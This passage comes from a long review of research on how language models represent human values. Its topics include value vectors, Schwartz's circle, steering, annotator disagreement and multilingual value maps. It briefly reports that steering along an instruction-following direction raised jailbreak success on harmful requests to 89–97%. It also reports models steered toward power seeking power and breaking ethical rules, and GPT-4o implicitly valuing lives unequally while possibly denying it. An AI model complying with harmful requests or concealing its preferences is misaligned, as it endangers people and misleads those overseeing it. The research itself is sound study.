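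The p-value of 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the correlation of 0.51 overstates the certainty. Abootorabi and colleagues used the usual formula, which treats the 190 pairs as independent observations, and did not correct for the fact that the pairs come from only 20 vectors. A large error in the vector for humility, for example, would affect all 19 pairs that include it. A better test would shuffle the names of the 20 values thousands of times and count how often the shuffled correlation reaches 0.51. The result would probably remain significant, though with a much larger p-value. Weaker correlations, such as the 0.22 for raw activations, are less likely to remain significant.

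Overlapping labels are a more serious worry because they can by themselves make two vectors more similar. The team therefore repeated the test with as many single-label examples as it could find.

| Vectors | Original | New examples | Paraphrased | More single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, difference in means | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
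| Llama, difference in means | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

New examples and new wording changed the results little, but reducing the overlap between labels lowered Qwen's correlation substantially. About half of the examples in that test still had several labels. Abootorabi and colleagues point out that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, and attribute the change to a different mix of texts. But overlapping labels would inflate the result for raw activations too, so the drop fits both explanations.

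A stronger control would compare the circle with rival predictions. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) did this for a classifier that detects values in sentences, testing the real circle against a random order of the same values and against distances calculated from how often two labels occur together. Training the classifier with the real circle helped no more than training it with the random one. Adjusting the classifier's final labels with the real circle made them more consistent with the theory, while adjusting them with either rival did not. This result is less impressive because the measure of consistency came from the same circle. Both rivals would still be worth testing on value vectors. If label overlap predicts the angles between the vectors as well as Schwartz's order does, we can learn about the annotators' habits from those vectors but little about the model.

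### Understanding values or knowing how people write about them

A model can also match the circle without holding any values. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) ran the 57 statements of a questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values through ordinary text-embedding models. One statement, for example, describes a person's wish to live in a secure and stable country. They subtracted the average embedding and compared the similarities between embeddings with answers from people in 49 countries. The embeddings explained 55% of the variance in how similar the values were in the human data. The wording of the statements was enough to produce this match, since the models answered no questions and made no choices.

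The subtraction was essential here too. Without it, almost no similarities were negative, because all the statements have the same style and grammar.

It is somewhat surprising that this works, because psychologists found Schwartz's circle by looking at people's priorities, not the meanings of words. Two values are close together on it if people who care a lot about one tend to care about the other, and far apart if they tend not to. But opposing values, like other opposites, often come up in the same texts. An essay on arranged marriage, for example, is likely to discuss both tradition and self-direction.

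If a model's vectors for tradition and self-direction are close, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may fail to distinguish the two values, the vectors may reflect the texts' shared topic, or the circle may be the wrong prediction for similarities between texts. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate how similar the example texts are in the values they express. If their ratings agree with the vectors and not with the circle, the model has captured the values in the texts correctly and the prediction was wrong.

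None of these cases would count much against the theory of human priorities, since its evidence comes from people. A match also adds little support to it, because the models learned from human writing and so don't provide independent evidence.

Some embedding spaces can't be used to test a theory of values because their makers built the theory into them. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) trains its embedding model on texts labelled using Schwartz's theory, Moral Foundations Theory and lists of duties and rights, pulling texts with the same label together. The resulting space follows the theories' hierarchies much better than an ordinary embedding model's does, which shows that the training worked.

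Kim and colleagues also count it as a success when the vectors for different values are at right angles, which makes the values easier to adjust separately. Schwartz's circle predicts other angles for most pairs. Their score for a pair is 1 − |c|, where c is the cosine similarity, so two opposing values with a similarity of −1, as the circle predicts, would get the worst possible score, 0. Comparing published results therefore requires knowing which arrangement the researchers wanted.

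### Opposed values with similar vectors

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict the circle. Its method, ConVA, uses ten of Schwartz's values. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair have the same setting, but a character acts on the value in one and against it in the other. Matching the settings mattered because, when GPT-4o wrote the two sides separately, the texts in favour of security were full of words such as "online" and "financial", and the security vector partly tracked those topics.

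In Llama 2 7B, an older chat model, values from the same Schwartz group had similar vectors, as the theory predicts. But some opposing values, such as security and self-direction, also had similar vectors. Jin and colleagues conclude that language models "do not replicate the human value system".

They don't mention centring their vectors, which could explain why their results disagree with those of Abootorabi and colleagues. Suppose the security vector is (3, 1) and the self-direction vector is (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so the two values look similar. But if the average of all the value vectors is (3, 0), centring the vectors by subtracting it gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites.

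*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), another study of ten Schwartz values, fits this explanation. It compares vectors for values that a model expresses on its own with vectors for values that a prompt tells it to express. The parts shared by the two kinds of vector formed clusters that matched Schwartz's groups, and two principal components explained 72.5% of their variance. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first. Still, the example with security and self-direction only shows what could have happened. Jin and colleagues also used a different model, different texts, and probe weights instead of differences in means. Recalculating their similarities after centring would be an easy way to test the explanation.

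Whatever the angles, their vectors were good at controlling the model. ConVA adds just enough of a value vector v to each activation e for the probe to reach a chosen probability P₀ that the value is present:

ε = (log-odds(P₀) − (w·e + b)) / |w|

Here w and b are the probe's weights and constant, v is w scaled to length 1, and ε is the amount of v to add. If P₀ is 0.9, its log-odds are 2.2. With a current score of −0.8 and |w| = 2, the method adds 1.5 times v. If the score is already above 2.2, it adds nothing.

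Three people judged the answers and found that ConVA made the model prioritise the intended value in 79–87% of cases, compared with 47–52% for difference in means and 30–43% for asking in the prompt. It also worked when the prompt told the model to play someone who rejects the value. But the steering lowered the model's score on four subjects from the multiple-choice test MMLU from 0.476 to 0.272, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Adding a separate classifier that switches the steering off for questions unrelated to values brought the score back to 0.455.

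These results don't show whether the arrangement of the vectors is right, because the success rate only measures the effect on the intended value. If steering towards security also made the model more self-directed, the success rate would be the same.

### Graphs of which values change together

Researchers can also study how values relate by checking which ones change when another does, without using the angles between vectors. Kang and colleagues did this with the 17 questionnaire values they had studied in Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B. They collected answers under 101 roles and 25 autoencoder interventions, then used a standard algorithm to draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each value to the ones it seems to influence. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph of the same values, guided by Schwartz's theory and common sense.

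If the graph predicts side effects well, then when one value changes, the values its arrows lead to should change more often than the rest. The table gives the share of values that changed, on roles and questions that the team had not used to draw the graph.

| Model and intervention | Model's own graph: linked / other values | GPT-4o's graph: linked / other values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% / 56% | 51% / 60% |
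| Gemma, autoencoder entries | 57% / 51% | 43% / 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% / 47% | 45% / 50% |
| Llama, autoencoder entries | 74% / 46% | 49% / 55% |

The models' own graphs were moderately useful. GPT-4o's graph was misleading, since the values it linked changed less often than those it left unlinked.

Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' values have a different structure from people's, but the comparison can't show that because no human data went into the "human" graph. The 17 values also include items such as "social cynicism" and "anxiety disorder", which don't belong on Schwartz's circle, and the circle shows which values are compatible rather than which ones cause others to change. A fair comparison would apply the same algorithm to people's questionnaire answers. The experiment does support the practical rule that, to predict the side effects of steering a particular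 model, one should measure them on that model.

### Predicting the effects of training

Developers would benefit most from knowing how training a model on one value affects the others, since they can't write a rule for every situation. Liu's *may research note* (2026) tests whether the similarity between value vectors can predict this. It uses nine rules from AI companies' published guidelines, including bans on white lies, stereotypes and affirming a user's delusions. Liu trained a separate copy of OLMo-2 7B on each rule and then measured how well it followed the other eight. The effect of training on rule i on behaviour under rule j is

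M(i, j) = (a(i, j) − a(0, j)) / (1 − a(0, j)),

where a(i, j) is how often the trained copy puts rule j first and a(0, j) is how often the original model does. If training raises this from 60% to 80%, M is 0.5, because the model has covered half of the remaining distance.

Across the 72 ordered pairs of different rules, the cosine similarity of the value vectors had a rank correlation of about 0.32 with M. Similarities between ordinary sentence embeddings of the rules had a lower correlation. To estimate how much of M was predictable, Liu repeated the training with other random splits of the data, which gave a correlation of 0.8. Training a different model gave about 0.63, which is a more realistic upper limit.

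A correlation of 0.32 explains about 10% of the variation in ranks, and 0.63 explains about 40%. Comparing the vectors therefore gives a developer some of what they would learn by training a second model, with much less computation, but not enough to replace the experiment. Cosine similarity is also limited because it is the same in both directions, so the 72 effects share only 36 similarities. If a ban on white lies makes a model more careful about false impressions but the reverse isn't true, the similarity between the two vectors can't show that difference.

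Liu also mapped vectors for 20 principles from a public exercise in writing rules for AI. In OLMo, duties to do good and duties to avoid harm formed separate clusters. A second dimension seemed to separate principles about how an assistant should treat its user from principles about wider goods such as justice and free speech. The map for Llama 3.1 8B was similar. Neither division is part of Schwartz's circle, which describes what people want for themselves and others and has no category for a rule such as not claiming to be human.

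## Finding out what happens to conflict and disagreement

Doing good and avoiding harm formed separate clusters in Liu's map, and the two can conflict, as when a doctor has to hurt a patient to help them. People who object that such conflicts make a single "human values" vector contradictory are conflating four things, each of which affects a vector differently.

| Kind of conflict | Example | What happens in a vector |
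|---|---|---|
| Several senses of a word | A fair trial, fair hair, a village fair | A fixed word vector mixes the senses, and context can separate them |
| Competing values | The truth would hurt a friend | Honesty and kindness can have separate directions |
| Disagreement | Some people think taxes reduce freedom and others don't | Averaging cancels the disputed part |
| Logical contradiction | "Lying is always wrong" and "lying is sometimes right" | A vector makes no statement, so it can't contradict itself |

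The objection fails if taken literally, because only statements can contradict each other, and a direction is not a statement. A direction can place two contradictory statements at different points on the same scale. Contradictory labels only weaken a vector. If one annotator labels a text fair and another labels it unfair, the text is included in both averages, and its contribution cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. Ambiguity, competition and disagreement are more serious because they can change what the vector measures.

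### Words with several senses

Systems with one vector per word have to use the same vector for a fair trial and a village fair. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what such a vector contains. For a word with two senses, it is roughly

v ≈ (f₁v₁ + f₂v₂) / (f₁ + f₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the vectors that the senses would have had as separate words, and f₁ and f₂ are how often each occurs. The more common sense therefore dominates. The proof assumes a simplified model of text in which each passage has a topic and words that suit the topic are more likely to appear. In that model, a word's vector depends linearly on the average of its contexts, and the average over all uses is the weighted average over the senses.

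To test the formula, the team created artificial ambiguous words by replacing two unrelated words with one new token throughout Wikipedia. For 1,000 pairs, the new tokens' vectors in GloVe, a system similar to word2vec, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the predicted mixtures. The average was still 0.77 for 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

The senses are still present in the mixture, but the sum alone isn't enough to identify them, just as 10 could be 7 + 3 or 6 + 4. Arora and colleagues recovered them by fitting all words at once, building each from at most five of about 2,000 shared directions. Sparse autoencoders apply a similar idea to activations. The directions for "tie" included separate ones close to "trousers", "scoreline" and "cables", and a mistaken one close to "soprano".

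Context then determines which sense applies. The probability of a sense is proportional to its share of the word's uses, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the context favours it. Suppose 80% of uses of "fair" mean "just" and 20% mean a fairground. If a sentence about candyfloss multiplies the weight of the fairground sense by ten and halves the weight of the other, the weights become 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The fairground sense then has a probability of 2 / 2.4, or 83%.

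A transformer's attention layers also use context to change a word's vector, although not by this formula. They don't always separate related meanings completely. In some models that Cho and colleagues tested, even the vector for good grammar partly tracked moral goodness. Ambiguity is mostly a problem for value vectors built from word lists, because whole texts usually make the intended sense clear.

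### What averaging does to disagreement

Suppose two groups label texts for how much freedom they describe. They agree about prisons and censorship, but one group thinks tax-funded healthcare makes people freer and the other thinks it makes them less free. If s is the part their vectors share and u is the disputed part, the vectors are s + u and s − u, and their average is

½(s + u) + ½(s − u) = s.

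The shared part survives and the disputed part vanishes. With s = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the dot products with three texts are:

| Text | Activation | First group's vector | Second group's vector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dissident leaves prison | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Taxes pay for everyone's healthcare | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| A recipe for soup | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average works well where the groups agree, but it gives the most disputed text the same score as a neutral text such as a soup recipe. It also doesn't show how much the groups disagree, because two groups that agreed completely on s would have the same average.

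If the groups differ in size, the disputed part shrinks but does not cancel out. When a share p of the annotators belongs to the first group, the average is s + (2p − 1)u. At 70%, this is s + 0.4u, a weaker version of the majority's view that neither group holds. A researcher can therefore change the vector's direction just by recruiting more people from one group.

Computing a separate vector for each group avoids the problem. Half the difference between the two vectors is u, which a researcher can report alongside s. But this requires knowing who gave which label, and most papers on aligning AI with human values don't name a group. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the usual training methods aim mainly at average preferences, and that commercial pressure for consistent products encourages developers to smooth over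 disagreement.

### Two values in one dilemma

One person's values can also conflict. Reblitz-Richardson found separate but overlapping directions for six moral foundations, then tested what happens when two foundations conflict. The test used 300 scenarios written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one scenario, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller when following the protocol would mean hours more of agony.

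Each pair of foundations got a direction d in the same way as the single foundations, from a probe that separates the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences. If a and b are the directions of the two foundations, the share of d that they explain is

S = |projection of d onto the plane through a and b|²,

with d scaled to length 1. If a is (1, 0, 0), b is (0, 1, 0) and d is about (0.3, 0.2, 0.93), then S = 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13, so 87% of the dilemma's direction lies outside the plane.

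The real results in OLMo-2 1B were similar to this example. S averaged 0.118 at each dilemma's best layer, compared with 0.044 for pairs of foundations that were not in the dilemma, a ratio of 2.7. Choosing the best layer inflates the result, but the averages over all layers still differed, at 0.091 and 0.039. The 7-billion-parameter model had a ratio of 2.8. Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions than those that did not (0.273 against 0.196), so the directions contain some information about which values are at stake.

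Reblitz-Richardson goes further and concludes, for two reasons, that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". First, about 88% of a typical dilemma direction lies outside the plane of its two foundations, and this part may represent the conflict between them. Second, the two foundations contribute about equally to the part inside the plane.

The 88% is weak evidence because it could include anything that distinguishes the dilemmas from the texts about single foundations. The dilemmas are short narratives and the other texts are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson accepts that much of the remainder is probably due to this difference in style. A large remainder can also occur without conflict. The two care vectors built from different texts had a cosine similarity of 0.19, so each left 96% of the other unexplained, although that result came from a different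 model and method. A better control would be narratives in the same style in which only one foundation matters.

The equal contributions don't show that the model leaves the conflict unresolved, either. Both concerns appear in the texts because Claude was told to include them. If the model favoured care in half of the scenarios and authority in the other half, the direction learned from all of them could still weight the two equally. The model never had to choose between them, and the probe only distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences.

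When a model has to choose, it may form a single verdict. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) asked a model whether it supported or opposed 175 value statements. The first principal component of its activations followed the final decision more closely at deeper layers. Changing activations along this component also changed the model's judgements of sentiment, so the component seems to represent approval in general. The model could still represent both sides of a dilemma while reading it and settle on an answer later.

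Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for a link between internal conflict and hesitation. They trained one probe on examples of deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties, and another on utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. Their conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u),

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities and c = 2|p − 0.5| is a probe's confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.64. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0, because one of the probes is undecided.

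The team had three models answer each scenario ten times. Answers varied more where the probes were in conflict, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.36. But this explains only 8–13% of the variation, and harder scenarios might cause both the conflict and the varied answers. The probes' predictions also changed when the team paraphrased the scenarios. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or B, but did not improve its ethical judgements. It is therefore still unclear whether competing value directions make a model's answers less consistent.

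### What a single axis cannot express

However a model represents conflict, a single direction can't represent every pattern of human preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, found a simple case in which it fails. Three people rank three ways to spend a city's surplus:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospital | Tax cut | Police |
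| Ben | Tax cut | Police | Hospital |
| Chloe | Police | Hospital | Tax cut |

Ana and Chloe prefer the hospital to the tax cut. Ana and Ben prefer the tax cut to the police, and Ben and Chloe prefer the police to the hospital. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle.

Suppose the projections p onto some direction matched all three majorities. Then

p(hospital) > p(tax cut) > p(police) > p(hospital),

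so p(hospital) would be greater than itself, which is impossible. More data or a better model wouldn't help. The proof covers any method that gives each option one fixed score, including the scores that developers fit to raters' preferences.

Each person's ranking fits on an axis because it has no cycle. But if first, second and third choices get 3, 2 and 1 points, each option averages 2, so all three tie, even though in every pair, two of the three people prefer the same option.

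If the majority's preferences form a circle, a vector that doesn't reproduce it represents a way of settling the disagreement rather than those preferences. Leaving the circle out is still reasonable, because a circle is useless for making decisions.

An axis also can't show that two goods are incomparable, as a merciful pardon and a just punishment may be if Berlin is right. If a researcher gave both a score of 5, a slightly more merciful pardon would score 5.1 and rank above the punishment. But a person who couldn't rank the original two may still refuse to rank the new pair, which suggests they didn't see the original two as equal.

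Treating small differences in score as "no ranking" doesn't solve this. Suppose differences under 1 don't count, one pardon scores 5, and a much better pardon scores 8. If the person can't rank the punishment against either pardon, the punishment's score has to be within 1 of both 5 and 8, which is impossible.

### Several axes need a rule for choosing

Two axes can represent this case. The numbers below are again invented.

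| Option | Mercy | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Pardon | 5 | 1 |
| Better pardon | 8 | 1 |
| Punishment | 1 | 5 |

Suppose an option counts as better only if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The better pardon then beats the ordinary one, but neither can be ranked against the punishment. This rule preserves the conflict, but a judge can't use it to choose between pardon and punishment.

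The usual solution is to give each value a weight. With equal weights, the better pardon beats the punishment by 9 to 6. If justice counts double, the punishment wins by 11 to 10. The vectors supply the scores for mercy and justice but not the weights. A weighted sum also turns the two axes back into one, with all the limits of a single axis.

Other rules also have problems. Always putting justice first would justify a terrible loss of mercy for a tiny gain in justice. Choosing the option that wins on the most values can produce a circle, with three values taking the places of Ana, Ben and Chloe.

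*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes systems that let users input how much weight to give goals such as safety and helpfulness. This makes the choice of weights visible, but someone still has to decide what they should be.

Researchers can't simply infer how much weight a model gives each value from its behaviour, because its priorities depend on the situation. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave models dilemmas based on Schwartz's theory. Models expressed idealistic priorities when assessing values in the abstract and more pragmatic ones in concrete conflicts. Asking them to take one party's perspective shifted their priorities towards that party's side. Under pressure, they gave less weight to pleasure and more to security and achieving goals.

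### The same value in different languages

Disagreement between cultures raises the question of whether a value has the same direction in every language. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, built vectors for seven concepts, including fairness and truthfulness, in 16 languages. The vectors distinguished positive from negative examples with at least 65% accuracy in every language that was in a model's training data. But in a version of Llama 2 trained mostly on English, the English vectors were relatively separate from those in other languages.

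The examples were machine translations of English texts, so the experiment tested how a model represents the same content in different languages. It couldn't show whether speakers of Swahili and Finnish mean different things by fairness, and the team leaves cultural differences for later work.

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) started from Chinese social values instead. Four models supported the same option in a dilemma to different degrees depending on the language of the question. Yet vectors built from Chinese examples also steered the models in five other languages. The simplest explanation is that the languages share much of the direction, but a model's answers fall at different points along it in different languages.

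Different cultural values can also be linked within a model. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) steered three models along the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other, in line with correlations in the survey. Such a side effect may therefore reflect how values go together in people.

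### A map of models and languages

*High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniVaR, a separate embedding model that compares many values and languages at once. It takes other models' answers as input, so it needs no access to their activations.

1. The team collected 87 values from five theories and surveys and had language models write questions about them, such as whether to work overtime or delegate a task. It kept 4,296 questions.
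2. It paraphrased the questions, translated them into up to 25 languages and put them to 15 models, using eight of the models for training. This gave about a million training answers.
3. It translated all the answers into English, so that the language itself wouldn't give them away.
4. It trained UniVaR to give similar vectors to answers from the same model in the same language, and different vectors to the rest.

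UniVaR could then identify, with 20% accuracy, which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced an answer about values. Guessing would be right 0.8% of the time, and the best ordinary embedding model was right 4% of the time. On questions unrelated to values, such as programming tasks, UniVaR's accuracy was only about 2.6%.

The training treats every combination of model and language as a separate set of values, so it rewards UniVaR for using any clue to where an answer came from, including writing style and traces of translation. UniVaR's low accuracy on programming questions is some evidence that it doesn't rely on these clues, but it never trained on such questions, and clues in essays about duty may be absent from code.

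Answers in the same language mostly cluster together on a map of the results, whichever model wrote them. ChatGPT's answers about vaccination, for example, emphasised free choice in English and social responsibility in Chinese. The map also resembles the Inglehart–Welzel map in places, with Chinese, Japanese and Korean close together and English in its own region.

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave distances between languages in the first version of the work, which covered fewer models.

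| Languages | Distance |
|---|---|
| Arabic and Indonesian | 0.24 |
| Arabic and Japanese | 0.25 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 0.30 |
| German and French | 0.32 |
| English and French | 0.66 |
| English and Chinese | 0.77 |

The team explains the closeness of Arabic and Indonesian by shared Islamic values, but Arabic is almost as close to Japanese. English may stand apart because its answers were the only ones that weren't machine-translated, which is a simpler explanation than culture. Translation can't explain the whole map, though. Aya and JAIS, two models trained on a lot of translated text, gave similar answers across languages, even though their answers went through the same translation step.

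UniVaR is therefore useful for finding out which models and languages produce similar answers. Its dimensions have no labels, so a distance on the map doesn't show which values differ. UniVaR describes what models write in Arabic or Japanese rather than what Arabic or Japanese speakers value.

### Keeping the spread of views

More recently, researchers have tried to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts respondents to the World Values Survey into clusters by their scores on Schwartz's ten values. It records each cluster's average profile and share of the population, then places language models in the same space. In the freedom example, this method would keep s + u and s − u, each with a 50% share, instead of only s.

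A model can also learn directly what share of people give each answer. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model on survey questions put to Americans. On one question, 54% called education spending a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest ranked it lower or opposed it. The training rewarded the model for matching these percentages rather than for choosing the most popular answer.

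Jo measured the error by how much probability has to move between answers, and how far, to match the survey. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced the average error from 0.22 to 0.13. Adjusting how varied the untrained model's answers were, by the same factor on every question, only reduced it to 0.17, because this can't change which answer is most likely. How well the training carried over to other topics depended on how closely related they were. A model trained in a similar way on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability as a side effect.

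*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three ways to respect disagreement: matching the share of a population that holds each view, covering the range of views that people hold, and following one specified view faithfully. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. For example, an answer that lists every major position on car-free streets doesn't show how many people hold each one.

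Even a perfect match for a population can hide large errors about the groups in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose between A and B:

| | People who choose A | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% |

The model is exactly right about the population as a whole but has the two groups reversed. Checking each group separately would reveal the error. However, the fewer respondents each group has, the harder it is to tell a real difference between groups from chance.

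## Separating what a model knows about values from what it values

A model that matches every group's survey answers has learned a lot about what people value, but its own choices may not reflect any of those values. For example, a model can recognise that a boy in a story is cruel when he locks a dog in a shed, write convincing lines for the boy if a novelist asks for them, and refuse to help a user torment a neighbour's dog. All three require some representation of cruelty, but only the refusal is evidence of what the model values, in the limited sense of what it consistently tends to choose.

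Researchers build most value vectors from stories or arguments that the model didn't write, so the vectors primarily show what the model recognises. Steering doesn't establish that the model holds a value either, because a model that writes cruelly when a cruelty vector is added may only be playing a cruel character.

| What a cruelty vector might reflect | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|
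| Recognition | The vector sorts texts by how cruel they are, whoever is cruel in them |
| Portrayal | Activity along the vector rises when a prompt assigns a cruel role and falls when the role ends |
| The model's own choices | The vector predicts and changes what the model does without a role, in different wordings and when the choice has consequences |

### Answers with and without a value in the prompt

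*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares portrayal with uninstructed behaviour for ten of Schwartz's values.

1. The team took 26,334 opening questions related to the values from real chatbot conversations.
2. A model answered them once without instructions and once under a prompt telling it to value, for example, stimulation.
3. GPT-4o-mini sorted each set of answers into those that expressed the value and those that did not.
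4. The difference in means gave an "intrinsic" vector for the uninstructed answers and a "prompted" vector for the instructed ones.

To isolate what each vector has that the other lacks, the team subtracted its projection onto the other. For example, if the intrinsic vector is (3, 1) and the prompted one is (3, −1), the intrinsic vector becomes (0.6, 1.8), with 60% of its original length. To study individual neurons, the team used a shared axis, here (1, 0), and a perpendicular axis, here (0, 1). They treated one end of the perpendicular axis as unique to intrinsic expression and the other as unique to prompted expression.

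The table gives the average change in value scores when the team steered Qwen2.5 7B in five languages.

| Vector added | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic without the prompted part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted without the intrinsic part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

With the part they shared removed, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect on the questionnaire, while the intrinsic vector kept only 27%. In free-form answers, both kept about half. The prompted vector's advantage may therefore come largely from making the model pick the questionnaire answer that an instruction calls for.

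Steering with the intrinsic remainder produced more varied language than steering with the prompted remainder, with about twice the share of distinct word pairs. For achievement, frequent words in the text steered with the intrinsic remainder included "provide" and "consider", while the text steered with the prompted remainder often repeated "achieve" and "excellence".

The team subtracted each intrinsic vector from the matching prompted vector and found that the ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. They suspected that the average of these differences represents obedience to the prompt. To test this, they gave models harmful requests with prompts that encouraged compliance, and steered along the average difference. On one benchmark, the attacks' success rate rose from 13% to 97% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 27% to 89% in Qwen2.5 7B. Vectors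 built from answers that a model was instructed to give may therefore partly track the instruction, as probes trained on instructed deception can.

"Intrinsic" is a strong word for the other vector, which may partly track what the user asked about. The model had no instructions, but its input still included the user's question, and almost any model will write about tradition when asked how to plan a traditional wedding. Results on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, are better evidence that the vector relates to conduct. Steering towards power made the model seek power and break ethical rules more often, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

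### Ten numbers for each of 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* studies the question through models' behavior, using their answers to 242 items from the World Values Survey. The team placed each item in 625 situations, which combined five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, community risk and hierarchy. This gives 151,250 prompts per model, or about 16 million for all 106 models. The reported total is about twice that, 31.8 million queries, perhaps because models answered both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

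The answers become a score for each of Schwartz's ten values:

v = Σ_q w_q ⊙ Σ_a P(a | q) φ(a)

Here P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a to item q, φ(a) is that answer's score on each of the ten scales, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The weights w_q are 1, −1 or 0, depending on whether the item counts for a value, against it or not at all. Suppose an item on obeying one's parents counts for conformity and against self-direction. If a model gives 70% probability to an answer scored 1 and 30% to an answer scored 0, the item adds 0.7 to conformity and subtracts 0.7 from self-direction.

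The team concludes that models have values, defined as a latent and stable preference structure. The models' profiles were tightly clustered and mostly far from the human average. Their mean distance from it was 0.98 for closed models and 0.75 for open ones, compared with 0.53 between people. Individual answers varied between runs ("swing"), but models kept returning to the same positions and resisted correction ("rigidity").

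Tight clusters are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that gave every answer the same probability would have identical scores in all 625 situations, and those scores could easily lie outside the human range. The formula also reduces spread, because a model split evenly between 1 and 5 gets a 3 every time, while a person torn between them has to pick one. The team's first demonstration of rigidity comes from predicting emojis, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer, which is more like a stable bias than a value.

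The situations provide better evidence. Pressure changed the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism most, and barely changed those for universalism and benevolence. Random answers would not produce this pattern. Training models to be agreeable assistants could well have produced it, but it would still be a disposition.

A model could have an excellent direction for fairness in its activations and still have no tendency to choose fair options. With a direction for tradition, a researcher can rank any text on that value, including text the model would never endorse, but the ranking doesn't show where the model's own answers fall. A ten-number score gives the average position of those answers, but its ten dimensions come from the researchers' weights, and the score can't be added to an activation to see what changes.

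### Utilities from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for models' values in the choices they made. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which outcome the model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, reversing the order for half.

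The team then gave every outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the probability of preferring x to y:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If choices are random or often form cycles, no set of utilities will fit them well, so the fit measures coherence. The utilities predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for random answers. More capable models had a better fit, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle.

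The utilities could also be partly represented inside the model. Linear probes trained to predict each outcome's μ and σ² from the activations on its description did little better than chance in Llama 3.2 1B, but came close to the accuracy of the fitted utilities in Llama 3.3 70B.

This is evidence of a direction that orders outcomes as the model would choose between them, but the direction may only represent what the model knows about people's values. A model can choose less poverty over a kayak because it has learned which answer people think is better, and the probe would detect that knowledge just as easily. Choices that few people would defend are better evidence of what the model itself values. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny this preference when asked directly.

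That exchange rate comes from fitted curves of the form U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the rate between them is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a). With a = 0.1, a difference of 0.23 in b gives a rate of ten to one. Yet if the two variances add up to 1, the model would choose the favoured country only 59% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference combined with little sensitivity to numbers.

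### What happens when the question changes

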